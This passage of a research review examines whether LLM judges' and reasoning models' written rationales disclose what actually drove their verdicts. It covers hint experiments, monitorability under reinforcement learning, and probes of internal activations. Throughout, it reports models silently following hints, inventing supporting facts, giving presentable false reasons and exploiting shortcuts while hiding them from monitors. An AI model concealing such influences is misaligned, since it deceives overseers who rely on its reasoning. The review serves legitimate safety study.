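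In a separate test of remedies, telling the judge to distrust earlier reviews reduced Sonnet's harmful changes from 18% to 5%, but it also reduced the helpful ones from 30% to 12%. Such an instruction changes how much the note affects the verdict, and it could also change whether the judge's explanation acknowledges that effect. A judge told not to defer to a stated verdict may describe its decision as independent whether or not it is.

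### What is missing: the same test before and after training

These judges were all prompted general-purpose models, and none had been trained as a judge by outcome filtering or by reinforcement learning on verdicts. The results are still relevant to judges trained in those ways, because a filter can only keep explanations that the model already writes, and GPT-4o wrote none that mentioned the date.

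But training could make the judge less sensitive to labels, leaving it less to disclose, and could also change what the judge writes when a label does sway it. To separate these effects, researchers could run the label swaps on a model, train it as a judge with a reward for correct verdicts only, and run the swaps again. Each time, they would measure how often the judge names the label when the label changed its verdict. No published study appears to have done this with a judge, though hint experiments on question answering address the same problem in reasoning models.

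*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) describes a judge trained on pairs of answers that contain misleading cues, with the aim of making its verdicts resist them. The judge first imitates reasoning written by GPT-4o, with 100 examples for each type of bias. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for choosing the better answer despite the cue. Its reasoning may well discuss the cue, since the GPT-4o examples do, but imitating them doesn't guarantee that the reasoning will disclose when a cue has affected the verdict.

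Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) come closest to a before-and-after comparison in *Making Bias Non-Predictive*. They trained small Qwen models on exam questions with two options, so the task is answering rather than judging. Each question came with a false claim about majority opinion, such as that 90% of people choose a certain option. The claim pointed to the right option half the time, so it didn't help predict the answer. The reward favoured correct answers, with an extra penalty for following the claim to a wrong one.

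After training, a 4-billion-parameter model kept its original answer 80.0% of the time when a claim pointed to the wrong option, up from 63.6%. In samples of 50 reasoning traces per method, the share that acknowledged a conflicting cue and gave reasons for overriding it rose from 8% to 78%.

That rise does not show that the model became more honest about what influences it, because a trace that names a false majority and rejects it describes a cue that did not decide the answer. The published examples suggest that what a model writes when it gives in to a cue depends on its training. On a physics question where an "authoritative analysis" recommended the wrong option, the untrained model worked out the right answer, wrote that it should trust the expert, and switched. A model trained to imitate correct reasoning wrote that it should not let authority influence its judgment, did no physics,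 and chose the option that the authority recommended. Similar claims of independence appeared in 89% of that model's traces, compared with 15% before training, while only 12% of its traces drew on relevant knowledge of the subject.

Judges that learn from filtered rationales may have the same problem as the imitation-trained model, since they also learn by copying text that ends in the right answer. But the evidence comes from a different task, and *Making Bias Non-Predictive* offers only a tentative explanation of the pattern. The study also includes a version rewarded only for accuracy, which is much closer to how most judges are trained. That version was no more resistant to the claims than the untrained model, and the counts of what models wrote in their reasoning do not include it.

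## Hint experiments and training effects in reasoning models

In a hint experiment, researchers add a suggested answer to a question and check whether the model discloses in its reasoning that the suggestion changed its answer. In the label-swap experiments on judges, researchers asked for the verdict before the reasons and averaged over every explanation, including those with nothing to disclose. Hint experiments avoid both problems because the model reasons first and researchers count only the answers that changed. Several groups have also repeated the test during outcome-only reinforcement learning. But the models in these experiments answer exam questions rather than compare answers, so the results may not apply to judges.

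### Two ways to test a chain of thought

Turpin and colleagues (2023) introduced the method in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They biased prompts, for instance by putting the correct options in the worked examples in a pattern of positions, or by including someone's suggested answer. Models such as GPT-3.5 followed the bias, and their written reasoning (chain of thought) justified the biased answer without mentioning the bias.

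In the same year, Lanham and colleagues changed the model's reasoning rather than the question. They cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes into it, or replaced it with dots.

Turpin and colleagues' test measures disclosure, which is whether the reasoning mentions a known influence. Lanham and colleagues' test measures dependence, which is whether the answer changes when the reasoning is changed. A judge can show either one without the other. If it chooses answer B for its length and then writes "B is longer", the reasoning discloses the cause, but the verdict doesn't depend on the reasoning. If an "expert" label leads it to list B's merits and the list leads it to choose B, the verdict depends on the reasoning, but the reasoning doesn't disclose the label.

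Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, give a clear example of a disclosure test. They ask which culture, once known as the temple-mound builders, lived mainly on maize and squash. The model correctly answers "Mississippian". They then add that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is "Hohokam", and the model switches. In one response it writes that Mississippian seems to fit best but that it should respect the professor's choice. In another it simply asserts that the Hohokam were known for temple mounds, which supports the new answer with an invented fact. A second model reads each response and decides whether it admits the hint's effect, and merely repeating the hint doesn't count. The result is

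disclosure rate = switched answers whose reasoning admits the hint's effect / all answers that switched to the hint.

Models sometimes switch answers by chance. Chua and Evans found that models changed 1% to 5% of their answers for reasons unrelated to the hint, compared with 10% to 30% in response to most hints. When a question has four options, many chance switches are to an option other than the hinted one. *CRoS* (2026) describes a stricter hint test that uses open-ended questions, so a model is unlikely to guess the hinted answer. Chance is a bigger problem when a judge chooses between two answers, because if the hint favors the answer it first rejected, any chance switch will match the hint. A hint test on judges therefore needs several runs per pair, both with and without the hint.

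### How often models admit using a hint

Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested six kinds of hint on two reasoning models, using questions from MMLU, which covers a broad range of exams, and GPQA, which covers graduate-level science. According to the summary in *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet reported using the hint in only 25% of the answers it had changed, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

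Young then tested 12 open-weight reasoning models with the same six kinds of hint and found much higher rates of acknowledgment. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of the 10,276 cases where a model had switched to the hinted answer. Rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and parameter count explained almost none of the variation.

The same model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 74.8% in Young's test and 39% in the earlier one, so the higher average doesn't show that models have become more honest. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, the grader's definition of acknowledgment was broader, and the model may have been updated between the tests. Such differences make absolute rates hard to compare across studies.

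The scoring rule can affect the measured disclosure rate even more than the model being tested. For the professor hint, one of Young's methods counted any response containing a phrase such as "the professor believes" as disclosure and had a panel of models classify the rest. The resulting rate was 97.3%. When Claude Sonnet 4 instead judged whether the reasoning actually relied on the hint, the rate was 53.9%. Models evidently mention the professor almost every time, but often without presenting the opinion as a reason for their answer. If a judge's rationale mentioned that an expert wrote answer B and then praised B's clarity, a reader would likewise struggle to tell whether the expert's authorship influenced the verdict.

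Disclosure also varied with the kind of hint. Models disclosed using a stolen answer key 79.4% of the time, but disclosed following an answer they had supposedly given in an earlier conversation only 35.5% of the time. Chua and Evans suggest that models treat some influences as more acceptable to mention than others. If so, judges may be least likely to disclose the influences their instructions tell them to ignore, though the high rate for the stolen key does not fit this explanation well.

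#### The explanation that users see

Many reasoning models write a long chain of thought and then a separate answer for the user. Using a simple keyword search, Young found acknowledgments of hints in about 87.5% of the chains but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero. Young interprets this as suppression, but the prompt asked only for a choice between four options, which gave little reason to discuss a hint in a short final answer. Whatever the cause, someone who sees only a judge's final explanation may miss a disclosure that is plain in the chain of thought.

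Asking a model to explain its answer afterwards doesn't reliably help. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked three reasoning models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. They then inserted a sentence into the chain of thought saying that the model should avoid Einstein. The share of lists that included the expected item fell from over 99% to between 7% and 44%, depending on the model and the inserted sentence, so the reasoning did affect the answers.

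Hao and colleagues then asked the models why they had left the item out. When the inserted sentence gave a mild reason, such as that pseudoscientific groups had misused Einstein's name, the three models cited it 14%, 35% and 71% of the time. When it gave an extreme reason (hatred of humans), they cited it 1%, 5% and 18% of the time. They usually gave a more presentable reason, such as wanting to cover a range of fields. The models had not come up with the inserted reason themselves, which may make them less likely to admit it. Still, a judge that writes its explanation after its verdict could also give a presentable but false reason, even when its earlier reasoning did determine the verdict.

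#### Hints that nobody states outright

Most cues that bias judges are unstated. For example, judges aren't told which answer is longer. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) compares stated and unstated cues in 15 open-weight models with up to 1.6 trillion parameters. In one scenario, a user asks about a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The model learns the user's politics either from a short summary or from raw material, such as emails and browsing history. This information appears either in the user's message or in a tool's output.

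Among answers that matched the user's preference, all 15 models were less likely to state a decision to tailor the answer when they had to infer the preference from raw material, and also when the information came from a tool. Both results suggest that judges' stated reasons may omit cues that influenced their verdicts, because judges have to infer most cues from the answers themselves and often use tools when they assess agents.

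Coincidence may account for some of the gap. Each scenario has two sides, so some answers will match the user's preference by chance, with no influence to disclose. These chance matches make up a larger share of all matches when a cue has less effect. Answers matched the preference 58% of the time when a summary was in the user's message, but 43% when raw material came from a tool.

When Gema and colleagues told models to attribute every relevant piece of information to its source, the gap between user messages and tools narrowed on seven models and widened on four. On some of the seven, it narrowed mainly because silent tailoring became more common in response to user messages. A judge told to list every influence on its verdict may therefore still leave some out.

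#### Hints that take work to use

Models have more trouble hiding an influence that requires written work. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) tests this on eleven models. A simple hint gives the answer letter in a block of metadata, while a complex hint gives a calculation whose result stands for the letter. When using the hint required a calculation, the reasoning remained informative because it included the intermediate steps.

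A judge can notice that one answer is longer or has more headings without writing out any steps, so the usual biases of judges resemble simple hints. Checking a long proof is more like following a complex hint. A judge's reasoning should therefore reveal more about how it checked a proof than about whether length or headings swayed it.

### Reasoning models, ordinary models and imitators

DeepSeek-R1 learned to reason mainly through rewards for correct answers, with no reward for the steps in between. Chua and Evans compared it and two other reasoning models with ordinary chat models. All the models wrote out their reasoning before answering. The table gives disclosure rates, and its last column shows the highest rate among the ordinary models.

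| Hint | QwQ-32B | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | DeepSeek-R1 | Best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A professor's opinion | 47% | 68% | 59% | 13% |
| A black square beside one option | 17% | 35% | 25% | 3% |
| A long argument for one option | 16% | 47% | 34% | 2% |
| An answer inserted into the model's own earlier reply | 10% | 0% | 6% | 0% |

DeepSeek-V3, which shares R1's base model, disclosed the professor's influence only 7% of the time. The difference between reasoning and ordinary models remained when Chua and Evans accounted for mentions of hints that had no effect.

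This suggests that outcome-only training is compatible with more disclosure than ordinary chat training, but it doesn't show that the reward is the cause. The reasoning models' chains were also two to five times as long, which left more room to mention a hint. Even at their best rate, about a third of the answers influenced by a hint came with no mention of it.

Models can also learn to disclose influences by imitating another model. Before training on R1's reasoning, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters almost never disclosed the professor's influence. Afterwards, it did so 48% of the time. Disclosure of the black square transferred less well, at 9% for the Llama model compared with 25% for R1. Judges trained on a stronger model's rationales may likewise pick up its tendency to disclose or omit influences. RM-R1's first rationales came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which disclosed its use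 of hints in only 25% of cases.

#### Whether the reasoning changes the answer

Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, measured dependence in three types of model. Instruction-tuned models had learned from examples and human feedback, reasoning models had further reinforcement learning, and distilled models had learned to imitate R1's reasoning. Most questions involved common sense, story puzzles or arguments from a law-school admission test. These tasks are closer to judging than arithmetic is.

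The researchers had each model answer immediately and then again after reasoning. Distilled models changed their answers in 65% of cases, ordinary models in 25% and reasoning models in 24%. When reasoning models changed their answers, they were more likely than ordinary models to correct a mistake.

To see when the model settled on its answer, Lewis-Lim and colleagues paused it after each step and recorded

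c_i = P(final answer | question, first i steps).

If c_i is high from the start and stays flat, the model may have decided before it reasoned. Ordinary models mostly showed this pattern, except on hard science questions. In distilled models, c_i often jumped near the end of the chain. Results for the reasoning models were mixed. Distilled models also started out more uncertain, so they may have depended on the reasoning partly because they were worse at answering without it.

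Lewis-Lim and colleagues added hints and found that whether a model's reasoning disclosed the hint did not reliably show whether its answer depended on that reasoning. Some distilled models moved step by step towards the hinted answer without their reasoning mentioning that they were using the hint. Reasoning models often had high confidence in the hinted answer from the start, even when their reasoning acknowledged the hint.

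Judges trained on a stronger model's rationales are most like the distilled models, so their rationales may influence their verdicts. But unlike RM-R1, the distilled models in this study did not go through reinforcement learning after distillation, and that further training could weaken the influence.

### What changes during outcome-only reinforcement learning

Chen, Benton and colleagues also tracked disclosure during outcome-only reinforcement learning. It rose modestly at first, then levelled off well short of 100%. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) studied the early rise in more detail. They trained two small models, Qwen3-4B and a 1.5-billion-parameter distilled version of R1, on different kinds of problem. The reward depended only on correct answers and formatting.

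A separate model acted as a monitor and read the reasoning to decide whether a hint had affected the answer. Its score multiplies two rates:

monitorability = (share of influenced answers it flags) × (share of uninfluenced answers it clears).

A monitor that flags 80% of influenced answers and clears 75% of the others scores 0.60. A monitor that flags every answer scores zero, so mentioning hints regardless of whether they influenced the answer does not improve a model's result.

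| Training data | Largest gain in steps 0–300 | Further gain in steps 300–800 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | +0.17 | +0.03 |
| Mathematics | +0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | +0.06 | 0.00 |
| All types, including code | +0.15 | +0.09 |

The early gains are slightly overstated because Xiong and colleagues took the best score from the first 300 steps, and the best of several noisy measurements will usually exceed the starting score even if nothing has changed. The differences between kinds of training data are more informative. Training on instruction-following problems, in which an answer has to meet explicit constraints, helped most, while training on science problems made Qwen3-4B slightly harder to monitor, even on science questions. Models that got better at the tasks did not reliably become easier to monitor.

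Xiong and colleagues found that monitorability rose as the models' outputs became less varied and their attention to the prompt increased. Attention from the answer to the reasoning was, if anything, lower in the more monitorable models. This suggests that the models became better at mentioning what was in the prompt, not that their answers depended more on their reasoning. But attention is an imperfect guide to what causes an answer, and another test gave some evidence that the answers did depend more on the reasoning. When the researchers edited the end of the reasoning, the more monitorable versions of Qwen3-4B generally followed the edit more often.

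#### When following the hint pays

Xiong and colleagues added the hints only for testing, so training had not rewarded the models for using them. Models disclose their use of hints much less often when training does reward it. Chen, Benton and colleagues found that models taught by reinforcement learning to exploit hints mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) reports a similar result for arithmetic problems that came with suggested answers. Because 75% of the suggestions were correct, a model could earn about 75% of the reward by copying them. As training went on, the model increasingly followed wrong suggestions, but the share of its reasoning that mentioned them remained low. Four modified training methods, which made the answer rely more on the written reasoning, raised that share substantially.

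A judge's training data can create the same situation when the longer answer is usually the better one. The arithmetic result therefore seems more relevant to such a judge than the early gains Xiong and colleagues found. Disclosure is probably even less likely for the judge, because it would have to pick up on length by itself, whereas the arithmetic hint stated an answer outright.

#### When the reasoning and the answer disagree

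Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, trained a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, on questions about counting and spatial relations. A correct answer in the required format earned a reward of 1, and the right format alone earned 0.1. A separate model checked whether the conclusion of the reasoning matched the final answer. Zhao and colleagues call this match faithfulness, but in this report's terms it is consistency.

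As accuracy rose during training, the model's answers generally became less consistent with its reasoning, even on questions with nothing misleading in them. The model increasingly argued for one option and then gave another, which was often correct. This mismatch is strong evidence that the written conclusion did not determine the answer. A judge with this mismatch would conclude in favour of A in its rationale and then give a verdict for B.

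These visual questions may not have required written reasoning. When Zhao and colleagues suppressed the reasoning of five existing models of this kind, accuracy usually changed by a point or two, sometimes upwards. If a model can answer directly from the image, an outcome-only reward does little to preserve the link between its reasoning and its answer. Judges can also do without written reasoning on familiar comparisons, where those trained to give only verdicts did about as well as reasoning judges.

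Zhao and colleagues then rewarded only answers that were both correct and consistent with the reasoning, which helped preserve consistency. They also combined this reward with training examples that contained correct or misleading captions and opening thoughts. The model learned to follow the correct ones, which was an easy way to earn the full reward, instead of learning to tell them from the misleading ones. Results varied widely between random seeds, so the size of any one effect is uncertain.

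### Why the training results differ

The disagreement comes partly from measuring different things. Xiong and colleagues measured whether a reader can detect the effect of a hint, while Zhao and colleagues measured whether the reasoning and the answer agree. Both can be right about the same model, because it could become more likely both to mention a hint, such as a professor's opinion, and to give an answer that contradicts its reasoning.

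Three differences in training probably matter as well. The first is duration, since the gains come early and then stall. The second is whether the model can earn reward by using a shortcut it doesn't disclose. The models learned to exploit hints without mentioning them when this earned reward, and became easier to monitor when the hints appeared only in tests. The third is whether the model needs its reasoning to get the answer. In the visual tasks it mostly didn't, and consistency declined.

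A model's training before reinforcement learning may also determine what the reward can preserve. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen and Llama models on as few as eight mathematics problems. A Llama model neared its maximum reward after 55 steps, compared with 302 for a Qwen model whose earlier training had included more mathematics. Yet the Llama model's score on a standard set of new problems rose by only 10.8 percentage points, compared with 29.7 for the Qwen model. Many of the Llama model's correct answers followed reasoning that did not support them, which suggests that it had memorised the answers.

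Rahman and colleagues then trained Llama models on worked reasoning before reinforcement learning. These models more often wrote reasoning that supported their answers, and learned more from the later rewards, than models trained only on final solutions to the same problems. This fits the evidence that judges do better when they first learn from a strong model's reasons. But Rahman and colleagues measured whether reasoning supports an answer, which is closer to whether the reasoning is sound than to whether it discloses what drove the answer.

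This account is plausible but not established, because no single experiment has varied all these factors. For judges, it suggests that outcome-only training should do the least harm on difficult comparisons that require written checking and whose labels can't be predicted from surface features. Such training is much riskier on large chat preference datasets, where length and formatting often correlate with the preferred answer.

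### What happens when a model scores the reasoning

Chua and Evans also asked why ordinary models disclose so little. Developers often train such models with a reward model that scores the whole output, including the reasoning. To see which responses such a reward model would score higher, they took questions on which a hint had changed a reasoning model's answer. They sampled the model ten more times to find pairs of responses with the same final answer, one that admitted the hint's influence and one that did not. GPT-4o then scored each response separately from 0 to 10 for how well it followed the user's instructions.

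Excluding ties, GPT-4o preferred the unfaithful response in 63% to 71% of cases, depending on which model had written the responses. Some prompts told the responding model not to be swayed by the hint, so a response that admitted being swayed also admitted disobeying an instruction. But GPT-4o still favoured responses that concealed the hint's influence for the professor and black-square hints, where the prompt contained no such instruction.

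GPT-4o's scores were reasonable, given that it had no information that the hint had changed the answer. One response argued directly for its answer, while the other worked out one answer and then deferred to a professor. The second looks like worse reasoning, and in a sense it is. An evaluator that rewards reasons that look sound will tend to penalise an honest account of a bad decision.

GPT-4o acted as an AI judge here, so policies trained on a judge's scores may likewise learn to hide what influenced them. The result also supports the earlier concern that rewarding judges for sound reasons can make concealment more common. However, GPT-4o was only prompted to give scores, and no model was trained on them, so the experiment shows GPT-4o's preference but not how that preference would affect training.

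### Whether silence about a hint makes reasoning unfaithful

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that hint tests don't distinguish unfaithful reasoning from incomplete reasoning. A model produces its answer through a huge number of simultaneous calculations, too many for any short text to report. Reasoning that leaves out a hint might therefore still describe other real causes of the answer, but the hint test would count it as a complete failure.

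Zaman and Srivastava experimented mainly on small instruction-tuned models, with some checks on larger ones. At least 80% of the small models' switched answers failed the hint test. They then applied dependence tests to these failures. When they replaced the reasoning with three dots, the answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in as many as 60% in one. In another test, they trained the model to forget individual steps of its reasoning. For one Llama model, this changed the answer in at least half of the cases they could test.

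They also measured whether silent reasoning carries the effect of a hint. Let x be the question and x_h the question with a hint. Let c be the reasoning that the model writes for x, and c_h the reasoning it writes for x_h, which does not mention the hint. If p is the probability of the hinted answer, then

direct effect = p(x_h, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = p(x, c_h) − p(x, c).

The indirect effect is what remains when the hint is removed but the reasoning it led the model to write is kept. With the professor hint, this effect was above zero for all three small models on all three question sets, and often about as large as the direct effect. So the reasoning helped produce the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

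This is a good argument against calling such reasoning post-hoc, but the reasoning still doesn't fully explain the decision. When an "expert" label leads a judge to write a persuasive list of B's merits, a reader can't tell that the label determined what went into the list. Lewis-Lim and colleagues found the same pattern in distilled models and call such reasoning influential but unfaithful. Since faithfulness comes in degrees, it is perhaps best to call it partly faithful, with a serious omission.

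The indirect effect was not always positive either. When hints were in metadata, Qwen3-32B's silent reasoning made the hinted answer less likely. The model still switched to that answer, so the hint cannot have influenced it through that reasoning.

#### Sampling again to find a disclosure

Zaman and Srivastava's other main argument is that models often omit a hint because they have limited room. If so, further attempts should sometimes mention it. They sampled 128 responses per question and estimated the chance that at least one of k responses discloses the hint. If n responses follow the hint and c of them disclose it, that chance is

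faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k responses from n. For Google's gemma-3-4b and the professor hint, the figure approached 90% with 16 responses. For the other two small models, it stayed below 50%.

A model can often disclose a hint at least once in 16 responses even if it rarely does so in any single response. If it disclosed the hint in 13% of its responses to every question, at least one of 16 responses would disclose it for about 89% of questions (1 − 0.87^16). Someone reading a judge's rationale usually sees only one response. Repeated sampling shows that the model can disclose the hint, but it doesn't make the 87% of responses that omit the hint more informative.

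The measurement is also unreliable. Zaman and Srivastava report that only 36% of the disclosures their detector flagged were real, and that it caught only 31% of the real ones. Taking more samples raises the chance of at least one false alarm, so false alarms could account for part of the rise in disclosures under repeated sampling. The researchers repeated the dependence tests using only responses that contained no words from the hint, and the conclusions held, but this check doesn't cover the repeated-sampling result.

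For the small models, extra samples made almost no difference when the hint was in metadata or marked by a black square. Zaman and Srivastava argue that the contrast with the professor hint shows that the measure detects a real effect. But by their own reasoning, a model's repeated failure to mention a hint across many samples is a sign of genuine unfaithfulness. Limited space is also a poor explanation for the omissions that Chen, Benton and colleagues found, because reasoning that omitted a hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it.

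The objection limits what the experiments on judges can prove. When a date sways GPT-4o's verdict and its explanation cites clarity, the explanation omits the date, but clarity may also have influenced the verdict. Researchers could investigate this by adapting the indirect-effect test. They would save the rationale a judge writes before its verdict when B has the newer date, then insert that rationale into a prompt with no dates. If this made the judge more likely to choose B, the rationale would be carrying some of the date's influence without mentioning it.

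## Measurements of when the verdict is settled inside the model

In hint experiments, researchers use changes in the text to infer what drove an answer. If they have the model's weights, they can also examine its internal activity as it writes. If they can read a judge's verdict from that activity before it writes any reasons, the reasons may be post hoc. In the boiling-water example, a judge might already favour B when it finishes reading the answers, and then write a hundred words about A's mistake.

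### Probes and patching

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, which feed into the next layer. The last layer's output gives a probability for every possible next token.

A probe is a small classifier that predicts something from a model's activations. Suppose a researcher shows a judge 1,000 pairs of answers, records its activations just before it starts writing its rationale, and notes which answer it eventually picks. The researcher trains the probe on 800 of the pairs to predict the verdict from the activations. If the probe then predicts the other 200 verdicts well, the activations contained information about the verdict before the judge began its rationale.

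Activation patching tests whether a judge's activations cause its verdict, rather than whether they predict it. The researcher runs the judge on a pair of answers, then runs it again with the answers in the opposite order. They copy the activations at one layer from the second run into the first and let the first run continue. If the verdict changes, the copied activations were enough to change it.

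### Inside the judges

*Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, September 2026) applied both tools to 64 open-weight evaluators. The hardest test was a set of pairs from the LLMBar benchmark in which the better-looking answer is the worse one. The table shows how often each method agreed with the human label on that set, averaged over 50 judges.

| Method | Agreement with human labels |
|---|---|
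| The judge's verdict, averaged over both answer orders | 45.6% |
| Always choosing the shorter answer | 79.9% |
| Probe on the judge's activations | 84.6% |
| Probe after removing the influence of surface features | 68.6% |
| The same probe trained on shuffled labels | 50.7% |

Much of the probe's success came from features such as length, which predicts the label on this benchmark. But the probe still did much better than chance after the researchers statistically removed nine surface features. The activations therefore held information about quality that the verdicts did not reflect. On four of the eight benchmarks, a simpler probe did little or no better than averaging the verdicts over both orders.

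These probes were trained to predict human labels, not the judge's own verdicts, so they don't show when the judge's verdict was settled. They also don't show that the judge used the information they detected, and Mukherjee and Sitaram say explicitly that they have not established this. For example, a judge's activations could encode a mistake in response A while the judge picks A for its length.

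Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, describe a related ambiguity. Their judges decided whether solutions to mathematics problems were correct, and a probe at the verdict position caught more errors than the judge's probability of answering "yes". When 5% of the solutions could be reviewed, the probe caught an additional 1.3 to 22.5 percentage points of all errors. However, a judge usually believes that correct solutions are correct, so a probe trained on correctness could be tracking either the truth or the judge's belief. The probes were also less accurate on a different set of problems.

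#### Depth is not time

Mukherjee and Sitaram used patching on 41 of the judges, copying in activations from a run with the answers swapped. The copied activations first changed the verdict at a median of 58% of the way through the layers, and the researchers could first read the verdict directly from the activations at 91%. These depths are approximate because the researchers tested only ten depths, on 8 to 12 pairs per judge.

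Patching and similar interventions can identify a cause of the verdict without relying on anything the judge writes. When Mukherjee and Sitaram disabled a small set of attention heads (the components that move information between tokens), position bias fell by 33–54%. Disabling random heads reduced it by about 3%.

But finding that a verdict is fixed 58% of the way through the layers does not show that it was fixed before the reasons, because the model runs through all its layers for every token. In this study, the basic verdict took a single pass, with no rationale before it, whereas a 300-word rationale takes several hundred passes. A judge could work out its verdict entirely in a written rationale, and the measurement at the token that states the result could still be 58%.

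### Reading the verdict from the first token

Evaluators also commonly read a judge's verdict after a single pass in ordinary evaluation, because this takes little compute. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (October 2026) compared this method with letting the judge write and then reading its conclusion, in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*. They asked five small judges for a one-character answer. For the first-token reading, they took the verdict label with the higher probability, even if the judge would have started with another word.

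The judges sometimes ignored the instruction and started with an explanation. Three Qwen3 judges did this on 12% to 49% of pairs from a benchmark of technical questions, in at least one of the two answer orders. Villuri and colleagues pooled 924 such pairs and found that swapping the order of the answers flipped 89.7% of the first-token verdicts but only 47.5% of the verdicts read after the judge had written its response.

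A flip here means that the judge chose the same position both times, and in 827 of the 829 first-token flips it chose the first position. The early reading forced a choice before the judge had made one, and the judge defaulted to whichever answer came first, so the reading did not uncover a hidden verdict. Writing greatly weakened that default, but both methods were close to chance in accuracy on these pairs.

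When a judge did start with a label, that label was usually its final verdict. In samples of 300 such pairs for each of four judges, the opening label differed from the final verdict in 0% to 5.5% of cases. In these cases, the judge typically reasoned its way from one label to the other, so a verdict can change even after the judge has written it down.

The same problem may affect Mukherjee and Sitaram's results, since they also get their basic verdict by comparing the labels' probabilities after one pass. One of their judges, with 24 billion parameters, answered in the expected format only 0.3% of the time before fine-tuning. Some of the poor verdicts may therefore come from judges that had not yet settled on an answer. This is unlikely to explain the whole gap on LLMBar, because in Villuri and colleagues' tests, changing how the verdict was read changed accuracy by less than one point in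 seven of ten conditions, and by 6.7 points at most.

#### When the reasons come first

The verdict token is just as hard to interpret when it follows the reasons. In *Cherry-pick Override* (June 2026), Xu studied judges that check a claim against evidence and return "supports", "refutes", "conflicting" or "not enough evidence". The judges had to give their reasoning before the verdict. To find out how close the judge had come to choosing a different label, Xu recorded the probability of the verdict token in 279 responses from GPT-OSS-120B. The median was 1.000 and the lowest was 0.99998. Xu concludes that the judge had already committed to a label in its reasoning and that the verdict token merely copied it.

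Other papers report similar findings. *VERDI* (Qi, Dantsev and Sun, 2026) reports that token probabilities exceed 0.999 when judges give structured output. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) reports that uncertainty in reasoning models is spread along the reasoning rather than concentrated at the answer.

These probabilities show that the verdict was settled by the end of the written reasoning, but not when. A judge that decided while reading the answers, before writing anything, and one that weighed them until the last sentence of its reasoning would both give their verdict with near certainty.

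### Models that settle early and keep writing

In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) gave five small instruction-tuned models yes-or-no questions, such as whether a sentence about sport is plausible. They trained probes to predict the answer from the models' activations at the last token before the reasoning. They scored each probe by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, where 0.5 is guessing. The AUC was above 0.9 on most tasks. On logical deduction, where written reasoning generally helped the models most, it ranged from 0.69 to 0.88.

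Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, predicted the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B at each step of the chain of thought. They trained a probe on the activations so far, cut the reasoning off and asked for the answer, and had a separate model read only the text. If the first two methods succeed long before the third, the text reads as undecided when the answer is already predictable. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning performative.

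On MMLU, whose questions mostly require recall, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the start, while the text reader lagged well behind. On the harder GPQA questions, all three started near chance and improved together, though less closely in GPT-OSS than in DeepSeek-R1. For an MMLU question about the meaning of "New World Order", the probe was over 90% confident of DeepSeek-R1's answer before the reasoning began, yet the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times.

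Judges may show the same split, with rationales that read like deliberation but contribute little when one answer is plainly wrong.

Some of the visible hesitation was genuine. In 215 of 522 MMLU responses, the probe stayed at or above 90% confidence throughout. Moments such as backtracking or sudden realisations made up 2.0% of the steps in those responses and 4.5% in the rest. Boppana and colleagues take this difference as a sign that such moments reflect real uncertainty, but many still appeared when the answer was already predictable. They also found that neither changes in the text nor changes in the probe's output consistently came first.

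#### Early commitment as a sign of a shortcut

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, tested whether early commitment to an answer can expose a model exploiting a giveaway. In one setting, they used outcome-only reinforcement learning to train small models on mathematics problems whose index number was the answer. This setup resembles the preference data in which a formatting marker gave away the worse answer. They classed a response as a shortcut if the model was right with the giveaway and wrong without it.

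They used no probe. After each step of reasoning, they forced the model to begin its answer and computed

C = Σ_i p_i · log p_i,

where p_i is the probability of the i-th possible next token. C is close to zero when the model is almost certain what comes next, and more negative when it is unsure. In shortcut responses it tended to be high early on, whereas in the others it rose gradually. A score based on the whole trajectory separated the two with an AUC of 0.86 to 0.94 across three models in this setting, and 0.69 to 0.77 when the task was to reason about code. GPT-4o, which saw only the written reasoning, was less reliable in every setting. Two leading reward models also tended to accept shortcut responses, presumably because the reasoning looked convincing.

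Early confidence is a warning sign here because the mathematics problems were hard enough that a model without the giveaway should have had low confidence at first. On an easy question, early confidence may only mean that the model can already answer it. Even when a judge settles on its verdict early, its rationale can still state the real reason.

### Whether an early verdict is final

A probe may predict a verdict before the model has reached it, by detecting features of the question that will later influence the reasoning. Similarly, if answer B explains air pressure correctly and answer A does not, an observer can predict that a careful judge will choose B before the judge has compared them. Cox and colleagues found that their probes had detected general concepts such as "impossible" more than answer labels.

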